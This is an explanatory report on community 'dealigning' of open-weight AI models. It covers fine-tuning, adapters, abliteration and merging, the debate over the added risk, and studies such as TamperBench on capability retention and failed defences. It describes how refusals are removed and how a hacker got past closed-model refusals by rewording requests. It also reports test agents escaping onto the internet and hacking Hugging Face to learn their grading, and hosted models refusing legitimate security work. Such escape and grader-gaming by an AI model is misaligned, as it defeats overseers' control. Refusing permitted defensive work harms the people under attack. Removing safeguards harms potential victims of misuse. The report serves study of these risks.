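# Community fine-tuning and merging of open-weight AI models: does it produce more capable models without safeguards?

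## What open weights are and how people change them after release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight, unlike the models behind Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, hobbyists, companies and researchers have retrained, edited and combined open-weight models and published the results online. Many of these versions are better at a neglected language or a particular trade. Thousands of others no longer refuse requests that the original developer trained the model to decline. Their makers usually call them "uncensored". A more neutral term is "dealigned", which means that someone has deliberately removed the model's refusal behaviour after release.

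The dispute over dealigned models is about whether they only refuse fewer requests than the originals or are also more capable. One can change without the other because of how developers build these models.

### What is in the file

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A model with 70 billion parameters is, for practical purposes, a list of 70 billion numbers plus a short program that combines them with the user's text to generate a reply one word at a time. An algorithm sets the weights during training. Each time the model makes a prediction, the algorithm measures the error and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

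Developers train a model in two stages. The first, pre-training, runs on enormous amounts of text and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. It produces a base model, which has picked up grammar, chemistry and programming but only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations, then reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones. Some of this training teaches skills, especially mathematics and coding. Another part, called refusal training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

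Refusal training adjusts the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, rather than adding a separate component. In the report's phrase, such safeguards are "baked into the model parameters". The refusals are therefore part of the model file, and anyone who can change the file can change them. The model also still has the knowledge that the refusals covered, unless the developer kept it out of the training text. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies that traced safety behaviour to sparse and fragile pathways inside the network, so refusals seem to depend on only a small part of it.

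"Open-weight" does not mean "open source", though people often use the terms interchangeably. Most developers publish the weights and keep the training data and training code to themselves. A modifier therefore cannot rerun the original training with the refusals left out and has to work on the finished product. (Many developers also publish the base model, which gives a modifier an earlier starting point.)

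### What changes when the company keeps the weights

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers gives users access through a website, an app or a programming interface. Besides training the model to refuse, it can filter inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that Anthropic does this with queries about hacking and biological weapons, according to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic had published a long catalogue of misuse it had found over eight months, which The New York Times covered in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. A developer could not compile such a catalogue for a model that runs on other people's computers.

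The UK's AI Security Institute says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access, which a developer permanently gives up when it publishes the weights. The developer can ship a filter with the model, but users can choose not to run it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate this loss of control in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

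Developers of open models do not dispute this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written partly on behalf of Z.ai, accepts that a developer has no way of knowing when someone removes its model's safeguards and uses the model maliciously. Z.ai is the Chinese company that publishes the open-weight GLM models.

Safeguards on hosted models also fail, most often through jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's safeguards through the fine-tuning service its developer sold. But a provider can patch a jailbreak or withdraw a fine-tuning service, whereas a change to downloaded weights is permanent, needs no special prompts afterwards, and passes to everyone who copies the file.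 *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of modified models, makes this distinction.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can put filters and account rules back. Hosting sites can also take down modified models, which the International AI Safety Report describes as a significant barrier to casual misusers. Neither measure affects people who already have a copy of the model.

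### The ways of changing a model

**Full fine-tuning** continues a released model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, updating all of its weights. A hospital might use medical notes, for example, or a law firm might use contracts. Training on examples in which the assistant answers requests the original model would have declined gradually removes its refusals. This can also happen by accident. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. Full fine-tuning is expensive for the largest models, and Tse and colleagues argue that the need for computing power and expertise mostly limits misuse at that scale to well-resourced groups.

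**Adapters** make fine-tuning much less expensive. The modifier freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, usually by a method called low-rank adaptation. Suppose one layer of the model is a table W of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, 16 million in all. The adapter consists of two thin tables, B (4,000 by 10) and A (10 by 4,000), and the model runs with W + BA in place of W. The product BA is also 4,000 by 4,000, so it can alter any entry of W, but the modifier trains only 80,000 numbers, or 0.5% of the 16 million. Because B has only ten columns, the changes have to follow a simple pattern, but that turns out to be enough to shift the model's manner, such as when it declines a request. People can share the adapter as a small separate file or add it permanently to the weights.

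**Direct weight edits** involve no training. The relevant one here is abliteration, which suppresses a model's refusal behaviour. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in language models is mediated by a single direction* that one direction in that space governs whether a model refuses. Abliteration changes the weights so that the layers can no longer move the point along that direction.

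Abliteration can change a model's behavior beyond refusal, although its users often present it as removing refusal and leaving the rest alone. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) describes a test in which Gemma and Qwen models, edited and unedited, made 21,600 weekly predictions of whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. The unedited models never refused, yet the edited models made different predictions. Abliteration made the Gemma model less confident and the Qwen model more confident. No version showed any real skill at picking shares, and the differences don't by themselves show that the edited models were worse.

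**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models into one, usually without further training. The simplest method averages the models' corresponding weights, which works only if the models have the same layout and, in practice, a common ancestor. Many methods instead use a task vector, which is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it started from. This difference represents what the model learned in fine-tuning, and a modifier can add it to another model of the same family. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) describes people merging dealigned models with others in the hope of better reasoning. People who merge models are seeking extra capability more often than people who make other kinds of changes.

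**Quantised copies** are compressed versions of a model that run on cheaper hardware. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits reduces that to about 35 gigabytes, small enough for a powerful home computer. A quantised copy will generally refuse requests if the original does, and won't if the original is dealigned. 10a Labs therefore counts these copies separately from the originals. Counting them together overstates how many times someone has removed a model's refusals.

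Compressing a model is very nearly just repackaging, but it rounds the weights, which can shift refusals a little in either direction. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found that a compressed copy of a small Llama model complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, while compressed copies of two small Qwen models moved slightly towards complying. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites older work with the same mixed pattern. These shifts are side effects, and compression does not produce a model without refusals.

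### Willing, still able, more able

A chatbot might decline most questions about medicines. If a user asks whether warfarin, a blood thinner, would suit a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls, it tells him to see a doctor. Someone could then fine-tune the chatbot until it stops declining.

Suppose the model used to answer 20 out of 100 such questions and now answers all 100, so its compliance rate has risen from 20% to 100%. Researchers normally calculate this rate on harmful test requests, and the medical questions are a harmless stand-in. Suppose both versions then take a medical exam and neither refuses to answer it. If both score 60%, capability retention is complete, meaning the model has kept all of its original test performance. If the original scores 60% and the modified version scores 54%, it has kept nine-tenths. Only a score clearly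 above 60% would be a capability gain.

In the case where both score 60%, the model has learned no medicine. But if six in ten of the chatbot's answers are right, the user used to get 12 correct answers to his 100 questions and now gets 60, so the model looks far better to him. A benchmark that marks refusals as wrong answers is misleading in the same way, because the model's score rises when it refuses less, even if it knows no more.

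He also gets 40 wrong answers, up from 8, and may not be able to tell which ones are wrong. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, applies the same reasoning to terrorism. A model's capability limits how much it could help, and its tendency to refuse determines how much of that help a user gets. The article measures uplift, which is what the model provides beyond what a person could have put together from ordinary public sources, and "confident nonsense" provides none. Marginal risk applies the same idea to a whole release. It is the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it.

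Most of the striking figures about dealigned models measure compliance. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, and modified models with 80.0%. These figures show that modification makes models more likely to comply, but they don't measure the quality of the answers.

The effect of removing safeguards also depends on the original model, because some open-weight models refuse very few requests to begin with. When AISI tested the hacking skills of two leading open-weight models in 2026, safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past that by asking again. Modifying a model like that increases its compliance less.

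### From volunteers to automation

Meta released its first LLaMA model, including the weights, on 24 February 2023, according to PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?* By that July, independent programmers and teams of volunteers were offering chatbots without the usual guardrails, according to the First Amendment Coalition's summary of a New York Times story. The first LLaMA was a base model with no refusal training, so volunteers who built on it had no refusals to remove. They trained it to hold a conversation without training it to refuse requests.

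Removal in the strict sense began once developers released open-weight assistants already trained to refuse some requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reviews academic work from 2023 and 2024 that showed how little data and money removal required. Yang and colleagues undid a model's safety training with roughly a hundred examples. Lermen and colleagues used an adapter to do the same to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing, after which the model refused about one request in a hundred. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones in these studies and the prices are out of date, but the finding that removal is cheap has held up.

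Abliteration followed in 2024, after the work of Arditi and colleagues. At first it took a specialist who understood the network's internals and could find the refusal direction for each model. In November 2025, a freely available program automated the whole process. The program accounted for more than half of that month's new dealigned models in 10a Labs' data. Opening the work to non-specialists probably mattered more than speeding it up. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* in May 2026 that a task once fit for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory now needs an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400. By then Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

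Very large models are harder to edit and run, and abliteration can damage them, but their size has not protected their safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a demonstration of this on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. In August 2026, engineers at the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI reported on 21 of the most popular open-weight language models. They could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026).

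## Three views of what community modification adds to the risk

Hardly anyone now disputes that a person with the weights can remove a model's refusals. People disagree about how much this matters, partly because they compare dealigned models with different things. Anthropic's security researchers and AISI compare a dealigned model with a hosted one of similar ability that is protected by filters and account checks. People who make dealigned models compare it with the original model, which already had the same knowledge. Defenders of open release ask what an attacker would have done without the dealigned model.

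### A capable release becomes an unguarded tool

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that uses a flaw in software to break into it) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, but gave access to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had a model as good. They found more than 10,000 in critical software. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that attackers now had such a model. GLM-5.3 could also build exploits from start to finish, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, judge that this significantly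 increases what malicious actors can do, and add that defenders can use the same abilities.

The reasoning rests on four premises:

1. Some open-weight models can now do things that would seriously help a criminal.
2. Removing a model's refusals is cheap and leaves most of its ability intact.
3. Nobody can take a release back.
4. Refusals and monitoring were holding back some people who would otherwise do harm.

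The best evidence that refusals can be removed without badly damaging the model is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 21 open-weight models by engineers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI. They attacked each model in nine ways and searched for the most damaging version of each attack. They set aside any result in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In the remaining results, at least one attack left each model above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, which counts how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model was willing to give it. The 21 models included five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had specially hardened.

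This result is stronger than a bare compliance rate because the study limited how much ability the models could lose. Without that limit, Hossain and colleagues got models that scored as harmful but might have been too damaged to help anyone. The 21 models were small, though, with at most 8 billion parameters. The study also covered models with 32 and 70 billion, but these are still far smaller than a model like Kimi K2, which has a trillion.

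AISI says that publishing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It is most concerned with timing. Open-weight models trail closed ones by some months, which gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare. After that, the same abilities may be available to anyone without the same safeguards.

AISI lists several benefits of open release and does not oppose it as such. Organisations can run the models privately, adapt them, and build on them without fear that a provider will change or retire them. Some of AISI's own safety research also needs access to weights. Its claim covers only models that are dangerous enough, without specifying how dangerous that is.

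The argument so far is mostly about release, and the community adds distribution. Anyone who can remove a published assistant's refusals can already get an unguarded model, but a published dealigned copy gives one to people who lack that skill. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calling such free distribution "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but publishing finished copies still makes a difference, especially for people with bad intentions and little skill.

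It is harder to establish that safeguards were holding anyone back. The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks they were, but he gives more weight to monitoring than to refusals. Attackers using a hosted model had to keep setting up fake accounts, and the provider logged everything they typed. If the provider later discovered them, the logs would reveal their methods, goals and targets. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that this effort and risk of exposure limited attackers' use of AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, removed both obstacles because a group could run it privately on eight data-centre chips. Saxe adds that fine-tuning it to agree to any request "should be trivial".

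If Saxe is right, attackers escape monitoring as soon as they download the model, before anyone has modified it. Refusals are then the only safeguard left to remove. Removing them takes little protection away from a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which refused few requests to begin with.

### The original developer sets the ceiling

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops an automated tool for removing refusals, and calls the safety training it undoes "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine".

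The remark rests on the claim that a model's ability comes from the enormous amounts of data and computing its developer used to train it. Someone who removes the model's refusals adds neither, so the edited model will answer more questions, but only with what it learned in that training. For example, the chatbot's exam score stayed at 60% when it stopped declining questions about medicines.

It follows that the developer's decision to release a model is the one to worry about. If the model can write working exploits, the developer has already made that ability available, no matter who later removes the refusals. Removing refusals from a model that lacks the ability adds little risk. Hossain and colleagues call safeguards that rely on what a model never learned "ignorance-based", though their own tests concern refusals. They also complain that developers often test safety only on the model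 as released. Anyone who holds Weidmann's view should agree, since a developer deciding what to release needs to know what the model can do without its refusals.

Weidmann's position is closer to Anthropic's than the tone of the two camps suggests. Anthropic's warning holds only if a model keeps its abilities after its refusals are removed, and Weidmann assumes that it does. They largely agree about what modification does to the model, but disagree about whether unlocking an ability it already had adds to the danger. It may not when the user is a skilled attacker with time to spare. But even though the model has learned nothing new, a person who could not have unlocked it himself can now use abilities that were out of his reach.

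A second argument for the ceiling concerns the base model, which many developers publish alongside the finished assistant. Anyone able to fine-tune the base model can make an assistant that never learned to refuse, as volunteers did with the first LLaMA. According to this argument, publishing the base model sets the release's minimum level of safety, and a dealigned assistant only lowers safety to that level. No safeguard in the assistant, however tamper-resistant, could have made the release safer.

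The argument holds for refusals, but only where the developer has released its base model. It is weaker for skills, because a hobbyist who starts from the base model has to reproduce all the skills that post-training adds, while someone who removes only the refusals from the assistant may keep them. Much can depend on this late stage of training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and the result was so much better at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held back the weights for safety testing. A public base model from before that fine-tuning would have been a poor substitute.

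A base model is also not reliably easier to turn to harmful use. Hossain and colleagues attacked both kinds of model and found some difference in how well they resisted, but which kind resisted better depended on whether the models were from the Llama 3 or Qwen3 family.

The fine-tuning of GLM-5.3 may also be a problem for Weidmann's view. Z.ai was improving its own model, but if further training can improve a finished model that much, perhaps an outsider with enough money could do the same. Saxe believes so. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) writes that attackers can make open-weight models more useful to them than closed ones by removing the safety training and then adding "gain-of-function fine-tuning", a term borrowed from virology, where it covers experiments that give a virus new abilities. Compliance tests cannot settle whether he is right.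 To show that he is, someone would need a modified model that outperforms its original at something dangerous, on questions that neither version refuses.

Andy Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about Hugging Face and the edited models it hosts.

### Attackers have other routes, and defenders need models that answer

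Many supporters of open release accept that modification is easy and irreversible, but argue either that it adds little risk or that its benefits outweigh its harms. The first claim is about marginal risk, and it fails if dealigned models give attackers a means of attack they did not already have. The second could still hold if defenders gain more than attackers from the same models.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) supports the claim that attackers have other routes by describing a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The firm OALABS Research studied a copy of his files, which he had left on a hijacked machine. He had limited expertise, and he typed vague requests and let Claude find the exposed services, write the exploit code and collect the data. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2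 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request, insisted that he had permission, and carried on.

Uren argues that permitted security testing and criminal hacking look the same within a conversation and differ only in the user's intent. He thinks the same man could now do as well with an open-weight model on his own computer. He therefore thinks governments should spend less effort on guardrails and more on securing the systems that people attack, though he does not conclude that safeguards are useless.

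The case counts against Saxe's belief that logging kept attackers away, at least for attackers this careless. The case may also be getting out of date. Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025, and the simple techniques that Fasano and colleagues used on GLM-5.3 failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested in 2026. If closed models have become harder to misuse, an open model without safeguards adds more risk than it did a year ago.

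But stricter safeguards also block people with legitimate purposes, and the best-known example is Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that in the summer of 2026, hundreds of AI agents OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how the test was grading them. The attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions and reached some datasets and credentials. Hugging Face asked a commercially hosted model to analyze the logs, but the model refused on safety grounds. The company then used GLM-5.2 to analyze them. Because GLM-5.2 ran on Hugging Face's own machines, no logs, credentials or data about the attacker had to go to an outside firm.

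Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who co-founded Coursera, told this story in a letter to his readers, *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026), and took it as proof that open models make defence easier. He compared a language model to a hammer, which does good or harm depending mostly on who holds it. Soon afterwards, his team had a similar experience when they wanted a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent that he and a colleague had just released. They tried Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, running Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but one stopped early and the other tried to switch to a less capable model. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) wrote that he could think of no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code.

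But the provider cannot tell whose code it is, so a model strict enough to stop the man with 14 victims will sometimes stop Ng as well. This is Uren's point from the other direction. Still, both episodes show that refusals have a downside, and that they can hurt someone who is under attack.

The two cases support publishing weights more clearly than they support removing refusals. Hugging Face and Ng used open-weight models, and nothing in Ng's account suggests that anyone had removed the models' refusals first. He says that models should decline some requests, such as those for detailed directions for harming people. The cases would support dealigned models more strongly if open-weight developers trained their models to refuse as readily as Anthropic and OpenAI do, because defenders would then need the edited versions. Closed providers can also vet defenders and give them freer access, as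 Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, but this works best for organisations large enough to be selected. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai stressed this limitation when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that advanced defensive tools should also reach small security teams and people who write open-source software.

Saxe favours wider access despite his alarm about GLM-5.2. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They also control the software under attack and can check it with AI before they release it. A skilled and well-funded team can already break into almost any organisation by ordinary means, so he thinks AI helps such a team less than it helps the defenders, who are currently losing. He also notes that AI has been good at writing deceptive messages for several years without transforming crime. He recommends getting the best closed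 models to defenders quickly, under monitoring, and having American companies publish more open-weight models. His argument depends on defenders adopting the tools and fixing what they find, and a small business running old software may do neither.

### How Nathan Lambert's view moved

Nathan Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects and has helped to build open models at the Allen Institute for AI. In his public writing, he has argued that the marginal risk is small and has revised that argument. In April 2026, he conceded in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open model at the level of Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares, which had concerned more hypothetical dangers such as GPT-4's help with biological weapons. In June, as governments began to restrict AI models, Lambert and Xu (2026) described openness as safe, secure and good for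 economic growth in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*.

Lambert went further in an article on 6 October. By then GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that had made Mythos seem so dangerous, and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but only as an acceleration of the existing trend, not a sudden jump. He said the people warning of disaster had made a prediction that events could prove false, and that they were "set up to be wrong". *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of the article, also reports from it that public information ties most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models, and that Lambert admitted he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the true answer would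 take years.

Within weeks there was a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab, which people called "Black October". In his podcast notes of 25 October, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) asked whether he and his co-host had been wrong about open-weight models, and why security experts talked about recent events so differently from AI experts.

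Lambert (2026) answered on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by the earlier article, "but I'm nervous about it". He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry works with software, and he gave more credit to those in AI safety who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He did not accept that anything like a catastrophe had arrived, and he expected people to muddle through. His example was an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in the Firefox browser. That is a serious flaw, but finding the exploit is only one of several steps in an attack, and the attacker would still have to plant such a page.

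Lambert's revision was honest, but his central evidence is still about as weak as it was. A month without a visible disaster is a short test. Only misuse of hosted models leaves logs with a provider that can report it, so closed models would dominate the list of known attacks even if criminals used open and closed models equally. Black October is weak evidence in the opposite direction, because a count of reported flaws cannot show how many of them attackers used or what model the attackers had.

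### Who stands to gain

Most of the people making these arguments have a stake in them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with much cheaper open-weight ones. A July 2026 article in Lawfare cited an Axios source close to the Trump administration, who claimed that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. George Kurtz, who told a conference in November that frontier capability was now available to anyone "with no guardrails", runs the security company CrowdStrike.

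The defenders of openness also have a stake in the debate. Z.ai publishes the GLM models. Ng has an open-source agent to promote, and Weidmann has his removal tool. Hugging Face hosts thousands of dealigned models, and Nvidia, which agreed to buy it this year, sells chips to the people who run them. Ng accuses the closed companies of stoking fear to capture their regulators. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi (2026) says in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the discussion shallow, at times apparently on purpose.

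The worry about unguarded releases does not depend on trusting Anthropic, because AISI and the academic researchers who built TamperBench share it. Neither has a closed model to sell, and AISI uses open weights in its own work.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement would shrink if people knew the answers to five questions of fact.

- How much of its ability does a model keep when someone removes its refusals? Anthropic and Weidmann both assume that it keeps nearly all. If it loses a good deal, dealigned models are less dangerous than Anthropic fears and worse answering machines than Weidmann promises.
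- Can outsiders add dangerous skills that the developer did not train in? The ceiling argument needs the answer to be no, or at least that doing so costs too much for most people. Saxe says yes.
- Does merging produce a model that is better than the ones that went into it? Merging needs little computing power, so if it adds real ability, hobbyists could raise the ceiling without paying for the training that now keeps most of them below it.
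- Who uses dealigned models, and for what? Lambert and Anthropic differ mainly over this, and it is the hardest of the five to observe.
- Can anyone do anything about it? Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control on publication but argues that governments can still act at certain chokepoints. If neither developers nor governments can do much, the sensible course is to harden the targets, even for someone who thinks the added risk is large.

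## Does removing refusals make a model less capable?

Anthropic and Weidmann both assume that a model keeps nearly all of its ability when someone removes its refusals. This assumption mostly holds on short tests of knowledge, but less well on arithmetic and on tests of whether the model repeats popular myths. There is little evidence yet about the long tasks that would matter most to an attacker.

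### Why refusal comes away from skill

Refusal training teaches a model when to decline. It can learn to decline chemistry questions without losing its knowledge of chemistry. Because training changes the weights only as much as needed to reduce the error, it usually leaves that knowledge in place and adds something like a switch that controls whether the model answers.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews several studies which found that safety behavior is largely separable from a model's other abilities. In the best-known one, Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction on 13 chat models. Suppressing it stopped a model from refusing and adding it made the model refuse, which suggests that the direction controls refusal and doesn't just accompany it. A second study found that the weights critical to safety made up about 3% of the total and could be separated from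 the weights that ordinary tasks depend on. A third found that a model trained to avoid toxic language kept the ability to produce it and had only learned to bypass that ability.

There is also evidence that networks represent harmfulness separately from refusal. If so, an edited model may still represent a request as harmful but answer it anyway.

Some researchers find that several directions in a model's activations, or a whole cone of them, control refusal, while others find that one dominates and the rest make small adjustments. Refusal that is spread across more of the network should be harder to remove without damaging the model. The developer of one removal method has reported that standard abliteration increasingly fails on new models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family, using 972 harmful requests. After standard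 abliteration, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. With a more recent method, the range was from 26 points below to 34 above. Some newer releases resisted removal better, but there was no general trend, and the results for the more recent method come from one run per model.

Fine-tuning can also damage a refusal mechanism this small by accident, as Qi and colleagues showed with harmless data. Hossain and colleagues saw the same effect and found that the models lost very little ability. A model's refusals probably fade because harmless examples don't train it to refuse.

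### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

TamperBench includes nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate accidental tampering, in which a developer fine-tunes a model on harmless data. Six train the model on harmful examples, with variants that use full fine-tuning, an adapter, several languages or formats borrowed from jailbreaks. The ninth disturbs the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights. For each combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result.

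An AI judge scored the answers for harmfulness on the StrongREJECT scale, where a refusal gets 0. The study measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. The 10% limit on losses is relative, so a model that started at 45% could fall no lower than 40.5%.

Every model exceeded 0.74 within that limit, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models without special hardening reached 0.86 to 0.90. Accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data was milder. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after such fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

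When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on capability loss and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59% to 18%, not far above chance. A high harmfulness score can therefore come from a capable model that has stopped refusing or from a broken one that agrees to everything. Allowing a loss of 20% instead of 10% also raised the harmfulness scores, most noticeably for two small Qwen models, so some of the extra compliance came with a loss of ability.

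The Llama 3 results suggest that a model can also keep some of the skills it gained in post-training. After tampering, the assistants scored slightly higher for harmfulness than the base models they came from. Both refused about equally often, so the difference seems to come from the quality of the answers. This pattern didn't hold for Qwen3, whose assistants refused more than their base models and gave poorer answers when they complied.

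There are two reasons for caution about the headline result. First, the exam used only 560 questions, so a score of 45% is uncertain by about four points either way, nearly as much as a model was allowed to lose. Using the same questions before and after removing refusals makes the comparison more reliable than that. Second, choosing the most harmful of 40 attempts favours damaged models that scored well by chance.

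Relying on one exam is another weakness. Hossain and colleagues defend this choice by noting that when MMLU-Pro scores fell by a tenth or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each did the same in 79% to 89% of cases. That doesn't show that the other skills hold up whenever MMLU-Pro scores do. The judge also rated whether a harmful answer was convincing, and a wrong answer can be convincing.

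The smaller study of larger models gave similar results, with size offering no protection in the range tested. After harmful fine-tuning through an adapter, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, against 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the smaller Llama model. One of the jailbreak formats brought Qwen3-32B to 0.88, almost the same as the smaller Qwen model's 0.89.

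### Defences that cost more than the attacks

Hardening a model means changing its training before release so that its refusals survive later tampering. TamperBench tested five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made with a different method. One method, CRL, reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26, but made no difference against malicious attacks. Another, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model got 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Part of that drop came from replies that left out the letter of the chosen answer, but most came from wrong answers.

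A second AI judge rated the TAR model as much safer than the undefended model after malicious attacks, with average scores of 0.41 and 0.76 respectively (lower is safer). Some of that difference may reflect how little the TAR model could still do, since poor answers also score lower.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, making 21 hardened versions, and attacked those as well. After the attacks, four of the defences left harmfulness scores within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models. The remaining two defences cut the Llama models' exam scores from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%, and the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after malicious attacks. The training data may have caused the drop in exam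 scores for one of these two defences, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture did just as much damage.

With careful tuning, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score after a deliberately limited attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The researchers tuned two defences this way, but with every version, models still scored at least 0.82 after the full attack. Anyone who has downloaded a model can choose the full attack, so the result against the limited one offers little reassurance. For now, an attacker can remove refusals while lowering a model's exam score by less than a tenth, whereas some defences lower it by more than half.

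### Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues edited the refusals out of GLM-5.3, a much larger model that needs data-centre hardware to run. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that this took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost roughly $4,400. The Anthropic researchers estimate that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the edited version refused between 2% and 12%. Its score on science questions did not drop. Other people had published modified versions within days of the model's release.

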